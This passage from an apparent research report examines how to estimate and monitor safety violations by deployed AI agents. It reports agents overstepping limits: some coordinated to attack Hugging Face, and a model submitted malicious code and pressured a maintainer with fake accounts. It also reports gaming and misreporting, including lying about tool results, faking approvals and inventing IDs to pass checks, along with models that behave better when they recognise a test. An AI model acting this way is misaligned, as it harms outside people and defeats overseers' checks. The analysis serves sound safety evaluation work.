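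Finally, each search was limited to 600 seconds. In principle, BOA could prove that no trajectory above the threshold is unsafe by exploring every trajectory above it. A search that runs out of time can't prove this, and estimates the unexplored part from a few random continuations. The tree of possible trajectories grows quickly with the length of the run, so for an agent that works for days, a search would cover only a tiny part of it.

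### Many agents are not many independent trials

When a company runs 1,200 copies of an agent, their chances of a violation can be far from independent, as an incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows. The best outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for which three researchers from two organisations spent six days at OpenAI.

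OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity benchmark in which each had to break into a piece of software. It meant to isolate the agents from one another. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and the agents assigned them began looking for ways to cheat. They noticed traces of other agents in the shared system for installing software, and one used that system to set up a message board. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours and about 1,200 within five days, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to find out how the benchmark's scoring worked.

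If each of the 1,200 agents had joined such an attack independently with a probability of 1 in 1,000, the expected number of attackers would have been 1.2, and the chance of ten or more would have been below one in a million. But the agents influenced one another, and together they reached goals that none could have reached alone. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and METR found that 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it.

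The share of 700 in 1,200 leaves out the many agents that never found the message board, so it is not the probability that an agent on this benchmark commits a violation. The investigators also relied on often unreliable AI tools to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts, and their data missed a small part of the activity. These problems affect the exact numbers but hardly weaken the conclusion that the agents acted together.

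Agents can fail together because their failures have a shared cause, such as the same faulty configuration, or because one agent's behaviour changes what the others do. The table compares these cases for 1,200 agents. In each case, an evaluator testing single agents in separate copies of the company's systems would measure a violation rate of 1 in 1,000.

| How the agents are related | Chance of at least one violation | Average number of violating agents |
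|---|---|---|
| They are independent | 70% | 1.2 |
| A shared fault, present with probability 1 in 1,000, makes all of them violate | 0.1% | 1.2 |
| Each may start on its own, but the first to do so draws in others until 700 take part | 70% | about 490 |

A shared fault makes a violation less likely but far more damaging when it happens. Influence between agents is worse because it also raises the average number of violations, and tests of isolated agents cannot detect that increase. The survival formula still holds if each agent's hazard accounts for the messages it has received, but a hazard measured without those messages doesn't apply once agents can communicate.

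Shared causes also weaken the protection a company gets from having a second agent approve the first one's deletions. If each agent makes the wrong decision 5% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.25% of cases. If their errors have a correlation of about 0.3, the average Li measured between two steps, both are wrong in 1.7% of cases. Using a different model for the second agent may not help much. On the network traffic dataset where errors were clearly correlated, two different models failed together about as often as two instances of the same model, because some inputs were hard for all of them.

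To estimate the risk from agents that can influence one another, an evaluator has to test the whole group and count each group test as one run. By the 3/n rule, the evaluator would need about 3,000 tests without an attack, or 3.6 million individual agent runs, to show that a group of 1,200 agents starts a joint attack less than once in 1,000 deployments.

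## Do test results carry over to deployments nobody has tested?

An evaluator can use a test result to put an upper limit on the risk in a new deployment only if they know how the new situations relate to the tested ones. Test runs without violations provide no evidence about situations that never appeared in the test. Developers can make tests more like deployment by using records of real use, but the results still go out of date as models, tools and users change.

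### How far does a test result stretch?

Let $Q(x)$ be the share of test runs that start in situation $x$, $D(x)$ the share in deployment, and $v(x)$ the chance that a run starting in $x$ breaks the constraint. Suppose that no situation is more than $M$ times as common in deployment as in the test, so $D(x) \le M\,Q(x)$ for every $x$. Then

$$p_{\text{deploy}} = \sum_x D(x)\,v(x) \;\le\; M\sum_x Q(x)\,v(x) = M\,p_{\text{test}}.$$

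The ratio $D(x)/Q(x)$ is called the *likelihood ratio*, and $M$ is an upper limit on it. Suppose the coding agent has completed 3,000 test runs without a violation, which supports a violation rate below 1 in 1,000. Credentials failed in 1% of the test tasks. At a messier company, they fail in 10% of tasks, but the tasks are otherwise alike. Then $M = 10$, and the same test supports only a rate below 1 in 100. To support a rate below 1 in 1,000 there, the evaluator would need 30,000 test runs without a violation.

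No finite $M$ exists if some deployment situations had no chance of appearing in the test. Let $\delta$ be the share of deployment runs that start in such situations, and let $M$ cover only the rest. In the worst case the agent breaks its constraint in every untested situation, so

$$p_{\text{deploy}} \le M\,p_{\text{test}} + \delta.$$

If the disk is full in 0.1% of deployment tasks and in none of the test tasks, this limit stays above 1 in 1,000 however many runs without a violation the evaluator collects. If every deployment task is of an untested kind, $\delta = 1$ and the limit is 100%.

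Another bound needs no $M$ and simply adds up the differences between the two mixes:

$$p_{\text{deploy}} \le p_{\text{test}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |D(x)-Q(x)|.$$

In the credential example, the added term is 0.09, so the limit is 9.1% instead of 1%. The bound can support a rate of 1 in 10,000 only if the two mixes are almost identical, so it is of little use for rare violations.

Finding $M$ for a general-purpose agent is hard because real requests rarely repeat word for word. The evaluator has to group them, for example into tasks with and without a credential failure, and assume that the tasks in a group are equally risky in testing and in deployment. This assumption fails if the test contains only credential failures that a colleague can fix within a minute, while those in deployment happen at night when nobody answers.

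The agent's tools may also respond differently in deployment than in the test, and small differences compound over a run. If each tool response is at most 10% more likely in deployment, a particular 100-step trajectory can be up to $1.1^{100}$, or about 13,800, times as likely in deployment as in the test.

### Replaying real conversations with a new model

One way to keep the likelihood ratio near 1 is to draw the test from real use. In work that OpenAI released in July, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this as follows:

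1. Take a random sample of users' conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, and cut each conversation off after a user's message.
2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search these responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Have a judge, which is another language model, count how often each known kind occurs, and use these rates as the forecast.
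5. After release, apply the same judge to real conversations with the new model and compare.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, from sexual content to lying about tool results. The sample left out business customers, programmers who use the model through their own software, and conversations with attached files.

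Across three releases and 20 categories, forecast and realised rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This makes the forecasts look better than they were, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. For the newest model, GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the forecasts and about 0.87 for reusing the rates of its predecessor, GPT-5.2.

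Predicting which rates will rise and which will fall is harder. Williams and colleagues compared their simulation with OpenAI's existing tests, which consist of real prompts that provoked misbehaviour in the past. Among the 13 comparable cases in which a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 (92%) and the existing tests in 7 (54%). Three of the existing tests' six misses concerned extremist content, where no model failed any of the tests, so they predicted no change. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the existing tests in 16.

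On average, the simulation's predictions were no more accurate than assuming GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. They were closer in 11 of 20 categories, but these included only 3 of the 9 whose rates stayed about the same, compared with 8 of the 11 whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The table shows some of the rates per 100,000 responses.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
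|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

*Calculator hacking* means using the web browser to do sums while pretending to have searched for something. The rates of calculator hacking and lying about tools both roughly tripled. The simulation forecast the increase in lying almost exactly, but it predicted that calculator hacking would become rarer, and its estimate was 21 times too low. An operator who needs to know whether a rate is 1 in 60,000 or 1 in 3,000 can't yet rely on such a forecast.

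The team improved its simulation and revised its forecasts after GPT-5.4 came out, but before anyone on the team had looked at the results. After seeing the results, the team corrected two mistakes, and both corrections made the simulation look worse.

### Where the forecast errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because people talk to the new model about different things, or because the replay differs from the real product. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 continue conversations that users had started with GPT-5.4 itself. Write $r(a \to b)$ for the rate at which model $a$ misbehaves when it continues conversations from model $b$, and $r(a)$ for its rate in real use. Then

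$$\frac{r(5.4\to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4\to 5.2)}{r(5.4\to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4\to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}.$$

The first factor on the right measures the effect of different conversations, and the second measures the effect of an unrealistic replay. The factors can partly cancel if one is above 1 and the other is below 1.

The largest errors came mainly from the replay. If the replay had been perfectly realistic, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects that the software it used to generate the responses differed from the software that runs ChatGPT, a problem it says it has since fixed.

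This is encouraging, but the conversations changed only slightly. The two models were versions of the same chatbot, released a few months apart to largely the same users. Even so, misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between the two models. Williams and colleagues conclude that a forecast should probably use only the most recent conversations.

### Simulating an agent's tools

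Replaying an agent's run is harder than replaying a chat, because the agent's next action may change files or send requests to other services. Letting an untested agent do this on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a language model, GPT-5.4, simulate the response to each tool call. They tried this on roughly 120,000 runs by OpenAI employees using Codex, the company's coding agent.

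The simulating model could consult the original run, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only versions of network services. To measure realism, another copy of GPT-5.4 compared a real continuation with a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these sources and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of them. Random guessing would give 50%.

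A result near 50% shows that typical simulated runs look real, but estimating rare violations requires the rare runs to be accurate too. Suppose the simulator wrongly reports that backups survived a command like the cloud provider's deletion command at PocketOS. If one run in 10,000 uses that command, the error hardly affects the 49.5% but hides the most serious outcome in the sample. An evaluator who knows which commands are dangerous could check the simulated results of those commands separately.

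### What replays cannot cover

Outside evaluators usually have no access to a company's conversations with users. Williams and colleagues tested a substitute, WildChat, a public collection of chats that users had with older OpenAI models in 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from 100,000 of these chats were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would misbehave less, compared with 50% for guessing. Old public chats are therefore somewhat useful for predicting how a new chatbot will misbehave, but nobody has validated a similar public collection for agents that use tools.

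The method in its present form cannot reliably detect very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 1 million. The estimators for rare violations described earlier could help.

They would not help with situations that are missing from the old records. Users ask an agent for what they think it can do. If last year's coding agent could not migrate a database, its records contain few requests to migrate one, and replaying them reveals little about how a more capable agent would handle the job. Williams and colleagues make the same point about new tools and abilities, and warn against taking their results as evidence that the method can withstand such changes. New abilities increase $\delta$ in the bound by an amount that can't be estimated from the old records.

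### Models that recognise a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If an agent behaves well whenever it sees a sign that it is being tested, tests that contain such signs cover none of the situations in which it behaves badly.

Many tests are easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues gave complete transcripts to a detector, a separate copy of GPT-5.2, and asked it whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, depending on the kind of test, but only 5.38% of real conversations. The detector recognised most tests by obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

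In the worst case, such tests could greatly understate the real violation rate. Suppose an agent classifies situations as this detector did and breaks its rule only when it believes a situation is real. It would recognize 98.9% of test runs as tests, so it could break the rule in only 1.1% of them, compared with 94.6% of real runs. The real violation rate would then be 86 times the measured one. If the agent recognized every test, the tests would show no violations.

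The detector was given the finished transcript and asked directly whether it came from a test, while an agent at work may never consider the question. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that it was in an alignment test in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs across two groups of such tests, and in 0.018% of real conversations. These figures probably better reflect the kind of recognition that affects behaviour, but a model can also recognise a test without writing it down.

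Replayed conversations largely avoid the problem. They were within a factor of 2.6 of real conversations on each of the study's three measures of awareness. The detector would therefore have labelled at most about 14% of them as tests, and in the worst-case calculation the real violation rate would be 1.1 times the measured one.

### An incident at the UK AI Security Institute

A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat real people as part of a test. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, was testing how well several models could solve a hacking challenge. Its staff had given the agents internet access and switched off some safety filters. A week after staff noticed unusual data transfers, UK AISI published its *Incident Report*, which found that an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs.

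Nine of those ten runs were among the 43 that used Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, according to the company's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst of them, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project, created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, and planted instructions meant to trick other AI coding assistants. In its reasoning, it described the people it was targeting as simulated. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

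In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, published in October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model would have stopped if it had known that the maintainer was a real person. They replayed the run from just before the attack. On long tasks, an agent's software periodically replaces the older part of the record with a summary. The researchers added up to 16 statements to that summary, indicating that the maintainer was a real person uninvolved in the exercise and that the agent was on the real internet. They then let Mythos 5 continue for up to 50 turns, with a simulator in place of the internet. Separately, they asked it about the maintainer and the scope of its task.

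After about four of the added statements, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it still continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 statements. Only an explicit section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" made a large difference, and even then the model continued the attack in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the 95% interval for that rate is roughly 3% to 31%.

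Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would cause real harm. So an evaluator who asks the coding agent whether it may delete production data can't infer from its answer what it will do in the ninth hour of a failing task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that safety training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they couldn't confirm this because they had no access to the training details.

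### One model, many violation rates

To find out whether the incident was a fluke, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking challenges, each starting after several failed attempts to solve it. Anthropic had meanwhile recreated a separate incident, in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library during an Anthropic evaluation. The table compares the resulting rates for Mythos 5.

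| Setting | What counted as a violation | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenge with real internet access | Any unauthorized action affecting real people or organisations | 9 of 43 runs (21%) | Anthropic |
| 100 simulated challenges | Trying to deliver malicious code to an outsider | 60% | Järviniemi and colleagues |
| Simulated version of the software-library incident | A severely harmful action | About 80% | Anthropic |
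| Replay from just before the attack, with 16 statements that the target is real | Continuing the attack | All runs | Järviniemi and colleagues |
| The same replay with an explicit instruction not to attack | Continuing the attack | 3 of 25 runs (12%) | Järviniemi and colleagues |

All of these rates come from hacking exercises with the usual safeguards switched off, so they don't measure how often Mythos 5 attacks people in ordinary use. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely when nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. That is plausible, but it is a judgement about untested situations, and the rates in the table cannot confirm it.

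Anthropic's pre-release tests had also given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. The company had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and contained mixed evidence about whether it was real. It has since added one, and it calls designing tests that represent real use an open research problem.

Other models did much better in the 100 simulated challenges. The rate was 32% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 1% for Claude Opus 5, 0.3% for the updated Mythos 5.1, and zero for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5. However, each of these results has a complication:

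- The newer Claude models suspected an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement is better behaviour and how much is better recognition of tests.
- GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, which was true. It might behave better, or worse, if it believed that they were real.
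- GPT-5.5 mostly gave practical obstacles as its reason for stopping, such as trouble creating an account. Its rate of zero may not hold where an attack is easier.

The researchers recommend counting misbehaviour as evidence of a problem even when the model's output states that it is in a simulation. This is sensible because Mythos 5's output included the same claim while it was targeting a real person. But under this rule, a violation in a test is more informative than the absence of one, so an evaluator has no sound upper limit on the rate of violations in deployment.

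### How long does a test result last?

Even a test on perfectly representative tasks goes out of date. A new model version changes how the agent acts in a given situation, new tools change what its actions can do, and new users change which situations it encounters. The bound $M\,p_{\text{test}} + \delta$ accounts only for the change in situations.

In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) measured how quickly evaluation results go out of date. They studied Zara, an agent that interviews job applicants by video for the recruiting firm micro1. Between March and August 2026, reviewers scored 2,611 of its interviews, in batches about two weeks apart, for problems such as interruptions, long pauses and frozen video.

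The raw scores barely changed over these months, because a stricter reviewer joined in May as the agent was getting better. On the same batches, this reviewer scored 0.79 standard deviations lower than the other main reviewer. After correcting for the difference, Zhang and Esposito found that the agent had improved by 0.53 standard deviations. Replacing an AI judge with a newer version can distort a measured violation rate in the same way, so both judges should score some of the same runs.

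The corrected scores also moved when the firm had not changed the agent. Zhang and Esposito model the agent's quality as drifting randomly, with a variance of $q$ per week. If $P$ is the variance of the latest estimate, the variance after $h$ weeks without a new evaluation is

$$P + qh.$$

Excluding the firm's three updates to the agent, a typical week's drift was 0.086 standard deviations. At that rate, the uncertainty reaches 0.18 after four weeks, 0.20 after about five, and 0.30 after twelve. The largest change the team saw around an update was also 0.20, so from about five weeks on, the firm could no longer tell whether a change of that size had happened without its knowledge.

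The five-week figure is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 1 to 21 weeks. Most of the drift between updates came from a single jump in late May, and without it the data are consistent with no drift. The old result therefore held until that jump. Zhang and Esposito could not establish the cause. Someone may have changed a setting that the firm's records don't cover, or the vendor may have altered the underlying model without changing its name. The applicants had also changed, with the share of interviews for software jobs rising from 17% in March to 27% in May.

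The firm's own updates could also raise the average score while making the worst failures more common. Around the April update, the overall score rose by 0.20 standard deviations, but the rate of critical failures, such as losing the call, rose by 4.7 percentage points. This comparison uses only four batches, and a fault in the recording system may explain part of the rise.

These scores measure the quality of interviews, so an evaluator can't assume that the five weeks also applies to a coding agent's deletion rule. But if test results expire at all, that limits how low a violation rate the evaluator can establish. If results last five weeks and the company can run 1,000 tests a week, it never has more than about 5,000 current results. If none of them shows a violation, they support a rate below roughly 1 in 1,700. To support a lower rate, the company would have to run more tests each week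 or find a reason to trust older results.

### Can tests of the model alone settle the question?

Many published safety scores belong to a language model rather than to a deployed agent. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, argue that such scores can't determine how a deployed system will behave. They write its behaviour as

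$$B = f(M, S, C),$$

where $M$ now stands for the model's weights, $S$ for the surrounding software, including instructions, memory and tools, and $C$ for the context, including the users, their tasks and human oversight.

Their example is a medical assistant that doctors ask about drug interactions. One hospital passes each question straight to the model and shows the first answer. Another hospital's software makes the same model ask about the patient's history, medication and allergies before recommending anything. The two systems behave differently although their weights are identical, so testing the weights alone cannot distinguish them.

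An experiment with 180 transcripts suggests that testing models and their surrounding software separately, then combining the results, doesn't work. Vishwarupe and colleagues gave three models the same instructions to help users check their answers. The instructions raised one model to the top score and had no measurable effect on another. The experiment measured how well the models helped users check answers, not safety violations, but the effect of a written rule against deleting data could plausibly also differ between models.

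Existing tests leave out much of $S$ and $C$. Vishwarupe and colleagues audited 16 benchmarks and found none that scored whether a system helps its users verify its output. This matters for an agent that asks employees to approve deletions, because their approval doesn't prevent a wrong deletion if they can't tell which database the request refers to.

Tests of a model are still useful if the argument is right, and Vishwarupe and colleagues don't claim otherwise. If a model often deletes data without approval in a simple test, a company has good reason not to give it production credentials. A model's score would be enough by itself if the model followed its safety constraints with any instructions, tools and users, but showing that would require testing it with all of them.

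In practice, an evaluator has to test each combination that a company uses, and a change to any part can invalidate the result. For example, a new tool might let the agent resize storage volumes, which is harmless unless a customer keeps its backups on the volume being resized. Some protection carries over. The verified gate described earlier still works if the company replaces the model, but it may not be enough for a customer with a different cloud provider, where the agent may have another way to reach the data.

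## What can a runtime monitor detect or prevent?

A runtime monitor can detect a violation if someone has written a rule against it and the monitor receives the events that the rule mentions. It can prevent the violation only if it checks the action before the action takes effect. To know how much a monitor reduces risk, an evaluator has to know how often it misses violations, and the miss rate can differ greatly between kinds of violation.

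### From a rule to a monitor

*Temporal logic* extends ordinary logic with symbols for time. In this notation, the rule "never delete a database without earlier approval" becomes

$$\Box\,\forall d\,\bigl(\text{delete}(d) \rightarrow \blacklozenge\,\text{approve}(d)\bigr).$$

The box means "at every step", and the black diamond means "at some point before now". The formula requires that whenever the agent deletes a database $d$, someone has already approved the deletion of $d$. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula of the same form for destructive actions in general.

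Software can translate such a formula into an *automaton*, a machine with a fixed set of states and a table of moves between them. For a single database, three states are enough:

| Current state | After an approval | After a deletion | After anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Approved | Violated | Waiting |
| Approved | Approved | Approved | Approved |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

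The monitor starts in the waiting state and looks up its next state after every event. Here are two short traces:

- The agent reads a log, a person approves, and the agent deletes. The states are waiting, approved, approved, so the run complies.
- The agent reads a log, deletes, and then gets approval. The states are waiting, violated, violated. The late approval does not repair the violation.

The monitor stores only its current state for each database, so each check stays cheap however long the run lasts.

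The formula may be looser than the company intended, because one approval allows the agent to delete the same database any number of times. Approvals would be single-use, like those of the permission gate described earlier, if the automaton returned from approved to waiting after each deletion. A rule can also include a time limit. Kekatos and colleagues wrote a rule that allows an export only if the user consented within the past 24 hours. Their monitor passed an export made 12 hours after consent and flagged an identical one made after 48 hours.

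### Which rules can a finite record settle?

*Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (2024) credits Kupferman and Vardi with the terms *bad*, for a finite record that definitely violates a rule, and *good*, for one that definitely satisfies it. In the automaton above, a record is bad if it ends in the violated state, good if it ends in the approved state, and neither if it ends in the waiting state.

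Under a common definition, a rule is *monitorable* if a definite verdict always remains possible. For every finite record $u$, there must be some finite continuation $v$ that settles the matter:

$$\forall u\;\exists v:\; uv \text{ is good or } uv \text{ is bad}.$$

The deletion rule is monitorable because an approval or an unapproved deletion would settle it for any one database. The rule that every request eventually gets an acknowledgement is not monitorable, because no finite record can settle whether it holds.

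Researchers disagree about the exact definition, and Amjad and colleagues compare several versions. The choice matters for mixed rules such as "open a ticket first, and eventually answer every request". A monitor can detect a violation immediately if the agent does something else first. But once the agent has opened the ticket, no later record can show whether it obeys the rest of the rule. *Towards Partial Monitoring* (2021) calls such a record "ugly". The rule doesn't meet the definition above, but it meets a weaker one that requires only that a verdict be possible from some record. A company could monitor the first half as it stands and add a deadline to the second.

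Whether a rule is monitorable also depends on what the monitor observes. In the lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026), a verdict counts only if it is right for every execution that fits the observations. Suppose people approve deletions by phone and the monitor receives only the deletions. An approved deletion then looks exactly like an unapproved one, so the monitor can never reach a verdict. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, proves that an exact monitor is possible if and only if

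$$\text{obs}(\tau) = \text{obs}(\tau') \;\Rightarrow\; b(\tau) = b(\tau'),$$

where $\text{obs}(\tau)$ is what the monitor observes of trajectory $\tau$ and $b(\tau)$ is the correct verdict. Two trajectories that look the same must deserve the same answer.

UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) uses "monitorability" more broadly, to mean how well anyone can tell what an AI system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence.

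### Stopping an action before it runs

If a monitor only reads the log after each action, the automaton enters the violated state after the data is gone. This may be acceptable for actions that someone can undo, such as changing a setting. If an action is irreversible, the monitor has to receive it before the agent executes it, work out which state it would lead to, and block it if that state is "violated".

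Ferrando proves that such a check prevents every forbidden effect under the following conditions:

- Every relevant action passes through the check.
- Checks and actions happen one at a time, so each check uses an up-to-date history.
- The check rejects every action that would break the rule.
- An action never runs if the check rejects it or fails to give an answer.

The second condition is easy to overlook. If approvals are single-use and two agents request the same deletion at the same moment, both requests may pass the check before the approval is marked as used, and both deletions will go through. Some systems deliberately give up the last condition. For example, Elkoussy and Perez's system lets a repeated call through.

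A monitor also has to distinguish attempts from completed actions. If a blocked attempt leaves the automaton in the violated state permanently, a monitor that blocks everything in that state would refuse a properly approved deletion an hour later. Ferrando solves this by judging each request against the actions completed so far and keeping the blocked attempt in a separate audit record.

Blocking actions cannot enforce a rule that requires the agent to do something later, such as reporting every deletion, because when the agent fails to report, there is no action to block. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) uses the same automaton to block actions during a run and to score recorded runs afterwards. The scoring counts a missing report as a violation.

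### Agent-C

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, from December 2025, introduced Agent-C, which enforces rules while the model is writing its tool calls:

1. Developers write the rules in a small formal language. One rule says that the agent may open an order only after it has successfully looked up the customer by email, and only if the order belongs to that customer.
2. When the model writes a tool call, Agent-C adds the call to the record of the run. A solver, which is a program that searches for solutions to logical formulas, then checks whether any continuation could still comply.
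3. If none could, Agent-C discards the call and has the model write another one.
4. If the model runs out of attempts, it receives an error message and the call never runs.

Agent-C was tested on τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of a shop or an airline and must follow a written company policy. The table shows the results for the open model Qwen3-32B on the 115 shop tasks.

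| Safeguard | Runs that followed the policy | Tasks completed without breaking the policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% |
| DynaGuard, a language model that judges each call | 77.1% | 9.6% |
| AgentSpec, which checks calls against formal rules | 84.1% | 37.4% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% |

Without a safeguard, the commercial models Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 followed the policy in about 92% of shop tasks and 71% of airline tasks. With the Agent-C safeguard, they followed it in 100% of both, and the share of tasks they completed while following the policy rose by 1.5 to 4.8 percentage points. Agent-C made the average task take 44% longer with Qwen3-32B.

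The researchers translated the benchmark's English policies into formal rules themselves, and they measured conformance by checking finished runs against those rules. Agent-C blocks every call that would break its rules, so 100% conformance is the expected result if the software works. It does not show that the rules capture everything the English policies require. The paper also reports zero harm in 34 tasks with malicious customers, but this adds little because it counts harm only in runs that broke the policy.

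Approvals are another weak point because the agent records a customer's approval itself, by calling an extra tool named action_confirmed. If it called the tool without asking the customer, the record would still show an approval. Ferrando warns that a model's claim that someone approved an action is not evidence that they did. The permission gate described earlier avoids this problem by accepting approvals only from people.

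Writing the rules takes expertise, so the researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 translate the shop policy into rules. With the smaller model Qwen3-8B, Claude's rules gave the same conformance and completion rates as the handwritten ones. Dantas and colleagues are more pessimistic about automatic translation. In one benchmark they cite, 96.1% of GPT-4o's translations into a formal planning language were grammatically valid, but only 24.8% had the right meaning. Current models may do much better, since GPT-4o is old and describing a planning problem differs from writing a rule. But a mistranslated rule is dangerous because the monitor can report no violation when the agent has broken the policy.

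### When the monitor is another language model

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results, also on τ-bench. In its system, a language model reviews each proposed action and sends rejected ones back for revision. The same small model, either GPT-OSS-20B or GLM-4-9B, acts as both agent and reviewer.

The reviewer intercepted up to 94% of non-compliant actions according to the paper's abstract, or non-compliant actions in up to 94% of episodes according to its introduction. But in most settings, the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely. They often invented customer IDs to get past the identity check. After at least one rejection, they completed the task in at most 21% of cases. The whole process used 2 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

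The results probably differ from Agent-C's partly because this reviewer is weaker. Agent-C can check the shop's database to see who owns an order, whereas this reviewer relies on a language model's judgement. After three rejections, it also lets the last proposal through. The study is therefore better evidence against weak reviewers than against blocking in general.

Dantas and colleagues call this the most significant enforcement finding in their survey, but note that it rests on one study. They also report that AgentSpec prevented more than 90% of unsafe executions by coding agents in its own evaluation, though it did less well in the Agent-C study, which used different tasks and rules. They give the lowest certainty rating to seven of the field's nine main claims.

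### Replaying recorded attacks

In October 2026, Kekatos and colleagues tested a formal monitor by replaying recorded agent runs from existing benchmarks. In AgentDojo, attackers hide instructions in the data an agent reads. The main analysis uses AgentDojo's recordings of GPT-4o. STAC contains 483 attacks, each made up of steps that look harmless individually. Each of the monitor's five rules required approval before a class of risky action, such as deleting data, paying money or sending information outside.

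The rules flagged 71.8% of the STAC attacks and 70.1% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, but also 29.3% of harmless AgentDojo runs. If 10 of 10,000 runs contained a violation and the rules performed at these rates, they would flag about 7 of the violations and 2,930 harmless runs, so about one alarm in 420 would be real. Kekatos and colleagues consider the rules suitable for choosing runs for human review, but not for blocking.

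We can learn little about temporal rules from these results, because none of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs contains an approval. The user sends one message at the start and can't approve anything later, so the monitor flags every payment or outgoing email, as a simple list of risky tools would. In recorded τ-bench runs, the customer keeps talking to the agent, and 52.5% of runs contain an approval before the agent changes anything. Approval rules could work better there, but those recordings contain no labelled attacks to test them on.

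A monitor can also miss an attack because the record contains an approval. In one STAC chain, the agent called a tool named confirm_for_deletion and then deleted something. The monitor counted the call as an approval and raised no alarm, although every chain in STAC is an attack.

More specific rules did better. One flags a bank transfer only if the recipient is missing from earlier account records. It reduced false alarms on banking tasks from 44% to 24%, but detection also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%. The false-alarm rates are imprecise because they come from only 25 harmless banking runs. The rule also depends on trustworthy records, since an attacker who can write to them may be able to make a new recipient look familiar.

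The recordings also show how much the timing of the check matters. The table lists when a rule first flagged each attack.

| First alarm | Successful AgentDojo attacks | STAC attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Before the final harmful call | 52.4% | 11.8% |
| At that call | 17.7% | 61.5% |
| Never | 29.9% | 26.7% |

A monitor that checks each tool call before it runs could have stopped nearly three quarters of STAC attacks, while one that reads the log afterwards would have been too late for most of them. STAC exaggerates this difference because its designers put the harmful step at the end of every chain.

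### Why one rule language is not enough

Different constraints need different checks. In Ferrando's example, an agent that responds to computer failures must have approval and a recent backup of the system's state before it repairs anything, so the monitor has to check the order of events. The agent must also send its reports only to permitted recipients and include only permitted information, so the monitor has to check each report's address and text.

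Ferrando therefore connects several monitors to the same agent. Each receives only the information it needs, and a separate component combines their verdicts and decides whether to allow the action. In an experiment with one monitor for the order of events and another for reports, removing either left some requirements unchecked. The experiment shows the combination works as designed, but it does not measure how often real agents would get past it.

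Filtering the information each monitor receives can also change what a rule means. Suppose a rule requires an approval within the last six events, and the agent reads 20 log files after getting approval. If a filter removes the reads to save time, the approval appears to be the most recent event, so the monitor accepts it.

### What monitors miss

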